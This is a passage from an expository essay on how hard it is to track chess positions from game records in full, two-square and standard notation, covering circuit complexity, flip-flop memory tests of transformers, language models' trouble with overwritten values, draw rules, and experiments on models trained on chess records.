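| Assign by value | `var x = 4`, later `x = 2` | A square in full notation | AC0 |
| Assign by self-reference | `x = x + 5` | The side to move, which changes every ply | TC0 |
| Assign by reference | `x = y` | A square in two-square notation | NC1 |

The second level uses resets, which set a memory cell to a fixed value regardless of what it held. Once a reader has filled in the unstated writes, any stretch of full-notation moves amounts to a table with one line per square, and each line is either "keep" or a definite value such as "black knight" or "empty". Applying the same table twice has the same effect as applying it once, whereas a second swap undoes the first. A reset can't be undone because the old value is gone, so the system of tables is aperiodic, meaning that it contains no group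 larger than the trivial one, and therefore no non-solvable group such as S5.

The smallest reset memory is the flip-flop, a one-bit cell with three operations: write 0, write 1 and do nothing. In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a proof that flip-flops, connected in a fixed number of stages, can simulate every finite automaton that contains no groups. A model that handled flip-flops perfectly would therefore have the basic component for every problem at this level.

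### Testing transformers on the flip-flop

A problem that is easy for circuits can still be hard for a trained transformer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) isolates the task of remembering the last write. Its sequences consist of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instructions are w ("write"), i ("ignore") and r ("read"). After every r, the model has to give the bit that followed the most recent w. For example, the answer in "w 0 i 1 i 0 r" is 0.

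For any one square, a chess record in full notation is a sequence of this kind, but with more than two possible values. Entries that change the square are writes, and all the others can be ignored. An ordinary move changes two of the 64 squares, so on average about 97 per cent of entries can be ignored for a given square.

Liu and colleagues trained models on sequences of 512 symbols, in which 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore", 10 per cent "write" and 10 per cent "read". They tested the models on sparse sequences, with 98 per cent "ignore", and dense ones, with 10 per cent "ignore". Each test contained roughly 350,000 reads. The standard model was a six-layer transformer with 19 million parameters, which they trained 500 times from different random starting points.

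Nearly all the transformers made no errors on new sequences like those in training. They made scattered errors on the sparse and dense sequences, at rates that varied greatly between runs and even during a single run. A one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with 133,000 parameters, made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs, after one-twentieth as many training steps.

*Exposing Attention Glitches* shows its error rates for the rare sequences in graphs, but a later paper gives numbers for much smaller models. *PaTH Attention* (2025) tested transformers with one layer and two attention heads:

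| Method of encoding position | Like the training data | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (RoPE), the usual method | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Forgetting Transformer (FoX) | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

Guessing the value of a bit gives an error rate of 50 per cent, so on sparse sequences the usual design was not much better than guessing. This is partly because the models were small, with one layer, while those that Liu and colleagues trained usually had six. PaTH succeeded at the same size by changing how attention measures the distance between two items. The usual method counts only the positions between them, while PaTH also takes into account what the items in between are.

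### Why a possible lookup goes wrong

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do this task, so the transformers' failures were not due to a limit of their design. The first layer marks every write instruction and the bit after it. The second layer gives each position a score of 1 if it is marked and 0 if not, plus j/T, where j is its place in the sequence and T is the sequence's length. Every marked position then scores higher than every unmarked one, and the latest marked position scores highest.

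Neighbouring positions differ in score by only 1/T. Attention turns scores into shares that add up to 1, and such small differences hardly affect the shares unless the network first multiplies the scores by a large number. In the proof, this multiplier grows slightly faster than T. If all scores must stay between −σ and σ, no position can get a share larger than e^(2σ) / (e^(2σ) + T − 1). For σ = 3, this limit is 44 per cent at 512 symbols and 7 per cent at 5,120.

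The model may still answer correctly with a small share of attention if the ignored entries add nothing to the weighted sum, because then only the writes affect the sum. Diluted attention is therefore only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues also found models that concentrated on a single wrong entry, such as the first write in the sequence instead of the last.

They trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate the errors. Penalising spread-out attention reduced errors by about a factor of 10, and randomly deleting parts of the input representation during training reduced errors on sparse sequences by about a factor of 100, but neither eliminated them. Including both sparse and dense sequences in the training data worked best, and 6 of 25 runs then made no errors on the tests. This is encouraging for chess, because a model trained on game records often sees long gaps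 between writes. It could still make errors in games where some squares go unchanged for much longer than they did in the training games.

### Later architectures

State-space models do better on resets than on permutations. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) reports that they can represent the flip-flop exactly, even at finite precision. Such a model writes a value by multiplying the old one by 0 and adding the new one, and it ignores an entry by multiplying the old value by 1 and adding nothing. Scaling each number separately is enough for this, so Mamba's diagonal matrices suffice even though they cannot compose permutations.

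In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 small architectures on both kinds of task. Most learned the formal-language tasks within their theoretical reach, a group that includes the flip-flop. Attention-based and linear recurrent models scored close to zero on composing permutations from A5, while non-linear recurrent networks did much better. The scoring exaggerates the contrast between the tasks, though, because a permutation sequence counted as correct only if all its answers were right, while each flip-flop answer counted separately. The test sequences also resembled the training data, so the study did not check for the rare failures that Liu and colleagues found.

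*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested models on much longer sequences, of up to about 64,000 updates. Models with recurrent parts kept working at the first three levels of its hierarchy, including assignment by value. Transformers failed on longer sequences even at the write-once task. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that a transformer that computes with high precision only inside its attention step can solve some aperiodic problems but not all. So although full-notation chess is in AC0, a transformer may not learn a method that works at every length.

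### Overwritten values in large language models

Large language models face the same task when a text repeatedly updates a value. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 named items, such as "visual art" or "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. As the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. The wrong answers were mostly values that later updates had replaced. Telling the models to disregard the old values hardly helped.

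Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 per cent with three values per item to 3 per cent with 300. The models rarely made up a value. In 56 per cent of the errors they gave an earlier value of the right item, and in most of the others they gave no value. Wang and Sun had found that larger models resist this interference better, but here size explained only 6 per cent of the variation. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that their sample differed because it had more models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Scores differed widely between models, with OpenAI's o1 at 22 and Claude 4.5 Opus at 170 on a scale with a maximum of about 188.

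A chess record is much less demanding for the reader. Eighty plies touch each square 2.5 times on average, and 300 plies about nine times, although they touch central squares more often.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, examined the internal states of models that make these mistakes. In their simplest test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave an outdated value of the right variable in 331 of its 333 errors. It was almost perfect on texts of the same length without overwriting, so length alone did not cause the errors. In a second test, on conversations about changing preferences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. Even when the model answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 85 per cent, so the model still had the current value but had selected another.

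They suggest that many old values can together outweigh the current one. If the current value gets twenty times as much attention as each old one, twenty old values together get as much as it does. Consistent with this, old values received a larger share of attention when Qwen answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

Stronger models have largely overcome this simple form of the problem. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 questions, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. But Guo and colleagues also wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots. Their published example moves parcels in a cycle through slots S08, S09, S14 and S12 without naming the parcels, much as two-square notation gives the squares without naming the piece. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state correctly. Claude Opus 4.8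 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses were cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the researchers gave them the final state.

The logs were also longer than the simple texts and had more complicated rules, so copying may not account for the whole difference. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* offers a closer comparison, because it gave the same models tasks from all four levels. Several Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when each update named the new value, but their accuracy dropped with longer sequences when updates referred to other variables, and was close to zero on the hardest problems.

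## Standard notation: when the origin square is left out

Most published games use standard notation, or SAN. As with full notation, a last-write lookup can fill the square where a piece arrives, but a move written in SAN usually leaves out the square the piece came from. Working out which piece moved can depend on the rest of the position.

Leaving out the origin square makes records shorter. *PGN-Standard.txt*, the 1994 specification of the usual format for game files, gives the average length of a SAN entry as slightly more than three characters. Ng1-f3, which includes the origin square, has six.

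### When part of the origin has to appear

If two or more pieces of the same kind and colour could move to the same square, the writer adds the first of these that is enough to identify the piece that moved:

1. the letter of the file it left
2. the number of the rank it left
3. the full name of the square it left

The last game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against the IBM computer Deep Blue, reprinted in *Chess_db* (Angelopoulos and Wielemaker, 2026), has an example of each of the first two. At Black's fifth move, Kasparov's knights on d7 and g8 could both go to f6, so the move is written Ngf6. At White's seventh, Deep Blue's knights on g5 and g1 could both go to f3. Both were on the g-file, so the file letter would not have distinguished them, and the move is written N1f3.

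Very few moves need the full origin square. Angelopoulos and Wielemaker found one in an online game in which three white queens could reach e7. White's move was written Qf8e7, because one of the other queens was also on the f-file and the other was also on the eighth rank. Rooks never need the full square. The rank number is always enough for a rook that moves along a file, because no other rook on its starting rank could reach the same square in one move. Likewise, the file letter is enough for a rook that moves along a rank.

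Only legal moves count when deciding whether an entry is ambiguous. In an example from *PGN-Standard.txt*, White has knights on c3 and g1, and e2 is empty. Normally, a knight move to e2 would be written Nce2 or Nge2, depending on which knight moved. But if White's king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the knight on c3 is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose the king to the bishop. Only the knight on g1 can legally move to e2, so the correct entry is Ne2. A reader who overlooked the bishop could not tell which knight had moved.

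Some pins are only partial. In *Parsing PGN files*, Mensch-Maschine describes writing a program to convert game records into positions, and a game on which the first version failed. Two rooks seemed able to reach g8, and both were pinned. One was pinned along the back rank, so it could still slide to g8. The program had to distinguish this rook from the other, which could not make the move.

People do not always follow the rule. Mensch-Maschine would probably add the extra letter when writing a move by hand, even if one of the pieces was pinned, because a player may not notice the pin. The extra letter breaks the standard but makes the record easier to read.

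Both writing and reading SAN therefore require the position. H. G. Muller told Gauthier on a chess programming forum (*convert UCI output to SAN for html project*) that a program writing SAN has to keep track of the board and, to leave out unnecessary letters, test moves for legality. To read SAN, the software library *shakmaty 0.30.0* compares each entry with the legal moves in the current position, and has separate errors for an entry that matches none of them and one that matches several. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, instead uses two-square notation because that notation identifies the origin and destination without reference to the board.

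### Pieces that are easy to trace

Each player has only one king, so its origin is the square it reached on its last move, including castling, or its starting square if it has not moved. The same method works for a queen as long as the player has not promoted a pawn.

Bishops start in pairs, but each always stays on squares of one colour. The colour of the destination therefore shows which bishop moved, and the last entry for a bishop on that colour shows where it came from. Here are all of Deep Blue's bishop moves in the game against Kasparov:

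| Entry | Colour of the destination | Last bishop entry on that colour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Bd3 | Light | None | f1, from the start |
| 10. Bg6+ | Light | Bd3 | d3 |
| 11. Bf4 | Dark | None | c1, from the start |
| 14. Bg3 | Dark | Bf4 | f4 |
| 17. Bf5 | Light | Bg6+ | g6 |

The method fails only if a player promotes a pawn to a bishop and then has two on the same colour.

A pawn's origin square can mostly be worked out from the direction pawns move. A capture always includes the file the pawn left, so a white exd5 can only have started on e4. A plain e4 by White started on e3 if White had a pawn there, and otherwise on e2. White had a pawn on e3 if one had arrived there and, since then, no other piece had landed on e3 and White had not played e4, exd4 or exf4. Checking this takes a fixed number of lookups.

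In a game without promotions, a fixed-depth circuit can therefore find every king, queen, bishop and pawn from SAN alone. It must also check whether the opponent has since captured the piece, but SAN gives the captured piece's square for every capture except en passant, which the circuit can recognise from two neighbouring entries.

Rooks and knights are harder because a rook can stand on either colour and a knight changes colour with every move, so the destination alone does not show which of a pair moved. At move 13 against Kasparov, Deep Blue, playing White, had rooks on a1 and f1, and the entry is Re1. The rook on a1 could not get there because White's queen was still on d1, so a reader has to know where the queen was to tell that the f1 rook moved.

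### The same rook move after two different pasts

Suppose White has rooks on a4 and d4, and the rest of the fourth rank is empty. White plays Rh4. The rook on a4 cannot pass the one on d4, so the rook on d4 must have moved, and White now has rooks on a4 and h4.

If the second rook is on d6 instead of d4, Rh4 is again correct SAN, but this time the rook on a4 makes the move, because the one on d6 cannot reach h4. White ends up with rooks on d6 and h4.

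The difference can last for several moves. In one example, White has a king on g1 and rooks on a4 and d1, and Black has only a king on g8. In one game White begins with Rdd4, which needs the extra "d" because the rook on a4 could also go to d4. In the other, White begins with Rd6. After that, the two records are identical: Kf8, Rh4, Kg8, Rhd4, Kf8, Rd7, Kg8.

| White's entry | Rooks afterwards if White began with Rdd4 | Rooks afterwards if White began with Rd6 |
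|---|---|---|
| Rdd4 or Rd6 | a4 and d4 | a4 and d6 |
| Rh4 | a4 and h4 | d6 and h4 |
| Rhd4 | a4 and d4 | d4 and d6 |
| Rd7 | a4 and d7 | d4 and d7 |

Every entry is correct SAN in both games. Before Rhd4, for example, both rooks can reach d4 in each game, so White has to add the "h". Before Rd7, only one rook can reach d7 in each game, but it is the rook on d4 in the first game and the rook on d6 in the second.

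White may now play Ra5 in the first game but not in the second, because only in the first is a rook still on a4. However, a4 does not appear in either record. In full notation, the second record would contain Ra4-h4, and a single lookup would show that a4 is empty.

Rh4 overwrites h4 in both games, but it also changes how they differ. Before the move, one game has a rook on d4 where the other has one on d6. After it, the squares are a4 and d6, and by the end they are a4 and d4. The entries the games share never remove the difference, and a reader can follow it only by working out which rook made each move.

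### What theorists have and have not settled

SAN tracking is no harder than NC1, because a finite automaton can follow the game, as with two-square notation.

There seems to be no published result on whether tracking SAN is also as hard as anything in NC1, or whether it is as easy as tracking full notation. Merrill and colleagues discuss standard notation only in a footnote. When Walker and Lyons reviewed earlier work on chess state tracking in 2026, they cited only the paper by Merrill and colleagues for the theory.

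Since SAN names the piece, the encoding with a rook and four queens fails here too. A new proof could rely on hiding which square a rook had left, as in the two games above. It would need fixed strings of SAN entries that can rearrange five such possibilities in any way, with each string being correct SAN in all five cases. The example with two rooks only keeps two possibilities apart for a few moves.

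To prove that SAN is as easy as full notation, one would have to find a fixed-depth circuit that recovers the position from records of any length. The example rules out only the simplest design, which would search for the last entry that names a square.

Experiments with language models cannot settle the question either. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), models made fewer illegal moves with SAN than with two-square notation, but the researchers thought this was probably because SAN is more common in the models' training data.

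### Why ordinary games are easier

The YouTuber paralogical, in *rarest move in chess*, counted SAN entries in 5.2 billion rated games from the website Lichess, which contain 342 billion plies. The counts work out as follows:

| Type of move | Share of all plies | Share of these moves that needed part of the origin to avoid ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 27.9% | None, since captures always give the file |
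| Knight | 17.4% | 5.7% |
| Bishop | 15.2% | 0.0004% |
| Rook | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| Queen | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| King | 10.8% | None |
| Castling | 2.3% | None |

About 69 per cent of the entries are for pawns, bishops, queens, kings or castling, which are easy to trace unless a promotion has added a second queen or a second bishop on squares of the same colour. There were 906 million promotions, so at least 82 per cent of the games had none. Fewer than one game in 2,000 had a promotion to a bishop.

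Around 28 per cent of all entries are for a rook or knight and give no part of the origin. Many of these are simple too, since the player may have only one such piece left, or the other may still be on its starting square. When an entry includes an extra letter or number, it gives the file or rank the piece came from. If a player has lost one rook and has not promoted a pawn to another, the next rook entry gives the position of the remaining one.

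The counts suggest that a reader seldom has to look far back, though they do not measure the distance. An average game in the collection lasts 66 plies, in which each player makes fewer than five rook moves and fewer than six knight moves. A long chain of uncertain origins needs many such moves, so it usually takes a long game to produce one. Angelopoulos and Wielemaker found that only 1,858 of 311,327 games between strong players on Lichess in January 2023 lasted more than 100 full moves, and many of those they inspected were not serious contests.

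## Castling, en passant and draws: what must be remembered beyond the pieces

Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces and still allow different moves. Castling and en passant depend on earlier play, and so do some rules that end a game in a draw. For the two special moves, a reader can look up the history they depend on, even in two-square notation. Some draws can also be detected with a simple lookup, but detecting others is a problem that chess servers long treated as intractable.

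### The right to castle

Under FIDE's Laws, a player who moves the king permanently loses the right to castle, and a player who moves a rook loses it on that rook's side. White's king starts on e1 and the kingside rook on h1, so White keeps the right to castle kingside for as long as no entry in the record names either square:

`right(White, kingside) ⇔ ∀i [ ¬names(i, e1) ∧ ¬names(i, h1) ]`

This lookup works without identifying any pieces. The first entry containing e1 must be a king move, because nothing can land there while the king is on it. The first entry containing h1 is either the rook leaving or a black piece capturing it, and a rook that arrives there later has already moved. White's queenside right depends on e1 and a1, and Black's rights depend on e8, h8 and a8. If a record starts from a position other than the standard one, its FEN line lists the castling rights at that point,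 and the lookup covers only later moves.

The same test shows whether the two-square entry e1g1 is castling or an ordinary move by a rook or queen. If no earlier entry includes e1, the piece is the king and the move is castling. Otherwise the king has already moved and can't castle, so the piece must be a rook or queen.

Standard notation is less convenient because it often omits a rook's starting square. Suppose White has rooks on a3 and h1 and plays Rh3. If a pawn stands on h2, the a3 rook moved and White may still castle kingside later. If h2 is empty and a piece blocks the third rank between the a3 rook and h3, the h1 rook moved and White can no longer castle kingside.

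A player who has the right to castle may be temporarily unable to use it. The squares between king and rook must be empty, and no enemy piece may attack any square the king stands on, crosses or lands on. In the short form of FIDE's sample game, White's eighth move, Qe3+, puts Black in check, so Black cannot castle immediately. Black blocks the check with Be7 and castles a move later. White castles queenside at move 10, after the knight, bishop and queen have left b1, c1 and d1.

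These temporary conditions depend only on the current position. They can still be hard to check in two-square notation, because a black piece may attack f1 if it is a queen but not if it is a rook, and the S5 encoding hides which one it is.

### En passant from two-square entries

En passant depends on no history beyond the previous ply. To recognise the capture in the sample game's entries d7d5 and e5d6, a reader has to work out that both pieces are pawns.

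Black's pawns start on the seventh rank and never move backwards, so a black pawn on d7 must have been there since the start of the game. The entry d7d5 is therefore a pawn's double step if no earlier entry contains d7. Otherwise, it is a move by a rook or queen.

White's piece takes slightly more work to identify. A pawn needs two or three moves to get from the second rank to the fifth, so a reader has to trace the piece on e5 back at most three hops. Here it moved from e2 to e4 and then to e5, and no earlier entry includes e2. A piece that started on the second rank and has moved at most three times must still be a pawn, because promotion takes at least five moves. Since the number of hops is bounded, a circuit of fixed depth can do all this.

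The capture must also leave White's king safe. En passant removes two pawns from the same rank at once, which can open a line that no other pawn capture would. For example, if the only pieces on the fifth rank are White's king on a5, a black pawn on d5, a white pawn on e5 and a black rook on h5, capturing on d6 is illegal because it exposes the king to the rook. This condition can be checked from the position.

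Adding castling and en passant completes the legality query's circuit for full notation. Checking a move against all the rules of movement is therefore in AC0 when the record names the piece and both squares.

### Draws that need a claim and draws that do not

None of the nine articles that define a legal move mentions draws. After a draw, a knight move can still satisfy all nine, but no player may play it because the game is over. A reader judging a tournament record must therefore also check whether the game has already ended.

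| Situation | Effect | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same position for the third time | The player to move may claim a draw | Whole positions at different points in the game |
| 50 moves by each player without a pawn move or capture | The player to move may claim a draw | The last 100 plies |
| Same position for the fifth time | The game ends | Whole positions at different points in the game |
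| 75 moves by each player without a pawn move or capture | The game ends, unless the last move gives checkmate | The last 150 plies |
| Stalemate: no legal move, but no check | The game ends | The current position |
| Dead position: neither player could ever give checkmate | The game ends | Every possible continuation |

A third repetition does not affect which moves are legal until a player claims a draw. A player who touches a piece intending to move it loses the right to claim on that move. Walker and Lyons stopped their randomly generated games as soon as a draw could be claimed, so some of those games end earlier than the Laws require.

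Checking the 75-move rule means looking for a pawn move or capture in the last 150 plies. Full notation marks both. In two-square notation, a reader can recognise an ordinary capture because the last earlier entry naming the destination square shows that it was occupied. The reader can recognise a pawn move by tracing the piece back to its starting square, which takes at most six hops because a pawn makes at most six moves. The rule is therefore a lookup in either notation, once the reader has allowed for castling and en passant.

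### Comparing whole positions

Repetition takes more work because it requires comparing the whole board at several points in the game. Two positions count as the same if the same player is to move, pieces of the same kind and colour stand on the same squares, and both players have the same possible moves. The repeated positions can arise from different moves and need not occur on consecutive turns.

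Positions that look identical can differ in their castling rights. Suppose White still has the right to castle kingside, then moves the rook from h1 to g1 and back while Black moves a knight out and back. Every piece returns to its square, but this is a new position because White has lost that right.

Comparing FEN lines can produce the opposite mistake. After e2e4, the line records e3 as an en passant square even though Black has no pawn that could capture there. If both players then bring a knight out and back (g8f6 g1f3 f6g8 f3g1), the en passant field is empty and both move counters have changed. The lines differ, but the position has occurred twice under the Laws because the possible moves are the same.

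A circuit for full notation can recover the position after every ply in parallel and compare them. An eighty-ply game has 81 positions, including the starting one, and about 26 million ways to choose five of them. The circuit can test all these groups at once, so even fivefold repetition needs only fixed depth. Software does far less work by keeping a list of recent positions. It can clear the list after every capture or pawn move, since no earlier position can return. Under the 75-move rule, the list never needs to cover more than 150 plies.

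### Positions from which nobody can win

The game also ends at once when neither player could checkmate the other by any series of legal moves. King against king is the simplest such dead position. Recognising a dead position does not require knowing the earlier moves, but it does require ruling out checkmate in every possible continuation, including what chess composers call a helpmate, where both players cooperate to reach mate.

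A related rule applies when a player runs out of time. The player loses unless the opponent could not possibly give checkmate, in which case the game is a draw. CHA-Solver's *chasolver 3.0.0*, the documentation of a program that searches for helpmates, gives a position from a real Lichess game:

`5b2/p7/Pp3k2/1Pp1pBp1/2P1P1P1/5K2/8/8 w - -`

Five white pawns and five black pawns block one another. The white pawns are all on light squares and the black pawns all on dark squares, where the opposing bishop can never go. The program proves that Black cannot checkmate White even with White's help. White ran out of time in this position and the server awarded Black a win, although the Laws make it a draw. The position is not dead, however, because White could still checkmate Black if Black cooperated.

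*A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* (Ambrona, 2022) presented a method for deciding such questions and tested it on more than three billion Lichess games. Players and programmers had assumed that no computer could do this reliably. The current version has resolved every position in which a player ran out of time in more than seven billion games. On a sample of ten million such games, it averaged 33 microseconds per position and always took less than a second. It has no known failures on legal positions, but nobody has proved that it always finds an answer within its search limit.

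Dead positions are hard to recognise, but no theorem about long records explains why. An ordinary board has a fixed number of positions, so a circuit could in principle contain a table of all the dead ones, and the table would not grow with the record. Theorists study the difficulty by enlarging the board. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether a helpmate exists on an n × n board is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

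Their proof turns a sliding puzzle called Subway Shuffle into a chess position. The puzzle has coloured tokens on a network with one empty point. A token can move to the empty point only along a link of its own colour, in the link's current direction. Each move reverses that direction. The question is whether any token can ever cross a particular link.

In the chess version, a line of white bishops represents a link, and moving each bishop one step carries a token along it. A knight or a rook at a junction shows the token's colour. Walls of immobile pawns and bishops keep everything in place, while Black makes waiting moves with a trapped bishop. Black's king cannot move, so the first check is checkmate, and White can give it only by solving the puzzle. Brunner and colleagues remark that it is therefore PSPACE-complete even to decide whether a game is already drawn.

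The mating line may be exponentially long and consist almost entirely of bishop, knight and rook moves. The 75-move rule would end the game before mate, but a position is dead only if no series of legal moves leads to checkmate, and the definition of a legal move does not include that rule.

### The S5 encoding under tournament rules

Merrill and colleagues set aside the draw rules. Under the full Laws, their games would be short, because the rook and queens swap places without any pawn move or capture. Each swap takes twelve plies, so the 75-move rule would end the game at ply 150, halfway through the thirteenth swap.

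Repetition can end the game sooner. The four queens are identical, so swapping two of them restores the same position. After four such swaps in a row, the starting position occurs for the fifth time at ply 48. The stretches of padding repeat the position even faster, every four plies, because Black's king goes to h8 and back while White's goes to b1 and back. A game that begins with two padded stretches is over at ply 16.

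Extra pawn moves or captures could prolong the game, since each one restarts the 75-move count and prevents any earlier position from recurring. But a game can contain only a limited number of them.

### The longest possible game

That limited supply fixes the maximum length of a game. In *The longest possible chess game*, Labelle counts the moves that restart the 75-move rule. Sixteen pawns can make six moves each, for a total of 96, and the players can capture everything except the two kings, which adds 30. Opposing pawns start on the same files and have to get past one another, so eight of the pawn moves must also be captures, and so count only once. This leaves 118 stretches of play of at most 150 plies each, or 17,700 plies in all.

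Two consecutive moves that restart the count can be 150 plies apart if the same player makes both. If different players make them, the distance must be odd, so it is at most 149. Even the best schedule has to switch between the players three times, which loses three plies, so the longest game has 17,697 plies, or 8,848.5 full moves.

Futility Closet's *The Longest Game* (2020) describes a game of exactly this length, filling six pages of small type, that Tom Murphy VII of Carnegie Mellon University presented at SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference. Labelle also generated one, so games of this length exist. The claim that none is longer rests on the short calculation above, which Labelle presents as a belief, not a formal proof.

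A chess game had no maximum length before 2014, because players could decline to claim the draws then available. That year FIDE introduced the automatic 75-move and fivefold-repetition rules. The repetitions at first had to be consecutive, so players could avoid the repetition rule, but FIDE removed that condition in 2017. Either rule alone now makes every tournament game finite.

### What a length limit does to the theory

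If no record can exceed 17,697 plies, there are only finitely many records to judge. A circuit could use one AND gate to recognise each pairing of a record with a legal move, and a single OR gate to combine the results. Its depth would be fixed, so under tournament rules the problem is technically in AC0 in all three notations, and the NC1-completeness theorem does not apply.

Such a circuit would be useless in practice. Labelle estimates from random sampling that there are at least 10^29,241 possible games. AC0 allows a circuit of that size because the number is constant, so a programmer cannot determine from a finite limit alone whether a short method exists.

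The limit also applies only to competitive play. FIDE's Laws have two parts, and the rules on repetition and on 50 and 75 moves are in the second, the Competitive Rules of Play. Martin Rattigan pointed out, in a comment listed in Chess Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Longest chess game possible (maximum moves)*, that a game under the Basic Rules alone can go on for ever. The S5 encoding is legal under those rules at any length. It never reaches a dead position, because Black always has four queens and a rook, which are enough to give checkmate. Merrill and colleagues ignore draws, so they are studying a version of chess that the Laws recognise.

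Another way to remove the limit is to enlarge the board, as Brunner and colleagues do, but they study what could happen next from a position of growing size. Merrill and colleagues study what has already happened in a game whose record grows while the board stays at 64 squares. The proof that this problem is in NC1 depends on the fixed board, because the automaton that follows the game must have a fixed number of states.

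In practice, a model needs only enough depth for the lengths it will meet. In the experiments by Merrill and Sabharwal described earlier, models needed extra depth at lengths far below 17,697, but those lists had no draw rules. Only twelve swaps fit into a game before the 75-move rule applies, which is few enough for a shallow network. The longest possible game has room for at most 1,474 twelve-ply swaps, and to fit them all in, the players would have to restart the 75-move count more than a hundred times without losing the rook or the queens.

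## The first controlled test: transformers trained on two-square game records

In theory, a twelve-layer transformer is deep enough to follow an ordinary game in two-square notation, but it may not learn to do so from game records. Toshniwal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with models trained only on such records, and published the results at the AAAI conference in 2022. Their models are tiny by today's standards, with 85 million parameters and less than a day of training on one graphics card. The experiment is still useful because it compares two-square notation with something very close to full notation.

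### Asking a model where a piece can go

Toshniwal and colleagues used a public database of about 2.9 million games. They removed duplicates and any game shorter than 10 plies or longer than 150, then drew training sets of 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. The games averaged about 75 plies. The model had the architecture of GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model, but began with random weights, so everything it learned about chess came from these records. Each square was one token, the unit of text a language model processes, and the model was trained to predict the next token.

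A researcher can test such a model by cutting a game short and adding the start square of the next move. The record e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 leads to the position in the first section, with a white bishop on f1. If the researcher adds f1, the model's top-ranked next token is its prediction of where the bishop goes. Any of the bishop's five legal squares counts as correct, whichever move the player chose. An answer of g1 suggests an error about which type of piece is on f1, and g2 suggests an error about White's own pawn on that square.

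The test had 1,000 of these cut-off points. Each came after 51 to 100 plies, when the game had already diverged from every training game. At each, the researchers asked about the piece that the player moved next and, separately, about another piece that could legally have moved. They left out pawns, which have very few possible moves.

### Adding the piece letters

Two-square records cannot be used to ask the reverse question, where a bishop now stands, because they have no letter for a bishop. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore trained further models on records with a piece letter in front of some or all of the moves. In the RAP version ("randomly annotated piece type"), each move in the training games had a fixed chance of including its letter. A chance of 25 per cent worked best for the two smaller training sets and 15 per cent for the largest. In the AP version ("always piece type"),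 every move included its letter in both training and testing.

| Version | Three plies in training | The same plies in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-square | d2 d4 g8 f6 c2 c4 | d2 d4 g8 f6 c2 c4 |
| RAP | d2 d4 N g8 f6 c2 c4 | d2 d4 g8 f6 c2 c4 |
| AP | P d2 d4 N g8 f6 P c2 c4 | P d2 d4 N g8 f6 P c2 c4 |

AP differs from full notation only in punctuation, since each entry gives the piece and both squares. A RAP model is tested on two-square records, but its training included hints about which piece was moving.

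The table gives the percentage of answers that were legal. The start-square test works only for models trained with piece letters, because its prompt is a letter such as B and the answer should be the square of a bishop that can move.

| Training games | Version | End square, piece moved next | End square, another piece | Start square, type moved next | Start square, another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
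| 15,000 | Two-square | 74.0 | 65.5 | – | – |
| 15,000 | RAP | 88.4 | 80.4 | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| 15,000 | AP | 87.0 | 78.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 50,000 | Two-square | 92.9 | 85.8 | – | – |
| 50,000 | RAP | 94.9 | 87.9 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| 50,000 | AP | 94.7 | 88.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 200,000 | Two-square | 97.7 | 91.9 | – | – |
| 200,000 | RAP | 97.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| 200,000 | AP | 98.2 | 95.2 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

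The start-square test is the fairest comparison of the notations, because the RAP and AP models get the same prompt and only the record before it differs, in whether it names the pieces. After 15,000 training games, the RAP model gave 87 wrong answers in 1,000 when asked about the type of piece moved next, and the AP model gave 8. The theory predicts that the AP model will do better, since tracking the pieces in a record that names them takes only last-write lookups. But the AP model's training records also had a letter with every move, four times as many letters as the RAP model's, and its test records looked just like its training records. The experiment does not separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of an easier notation.

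With 200,000 games, the gap disappeared, and the RAP model made no errors on the type of piece moved next. For games of this length, more data compensated for the missing letters.

The end-square results also suggest that much of the early difficulty came from learning the task. Adding letters to a quarter of the training moves raised the accuracy of the model trained on the smallest set from 74.0 to 88.4 per cent, although the models with and without this training read the same two-square test records. The letters also made the model better at predicting real games. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely moves it was choosing among, fell from 23.6 to 15.9 on records without letters. With 200,000 training games, adding letters lowered perplexity only from 7.7 to 7.4.

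On the largest set, the three versions' scores for the piece moved next are too close to rank, because a test of 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of about one percentage point at this level of accuracy. For another piece, AP scores 95.2 per cent and two-square notation 91.9 per cent, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

### What the wrong answers had in common

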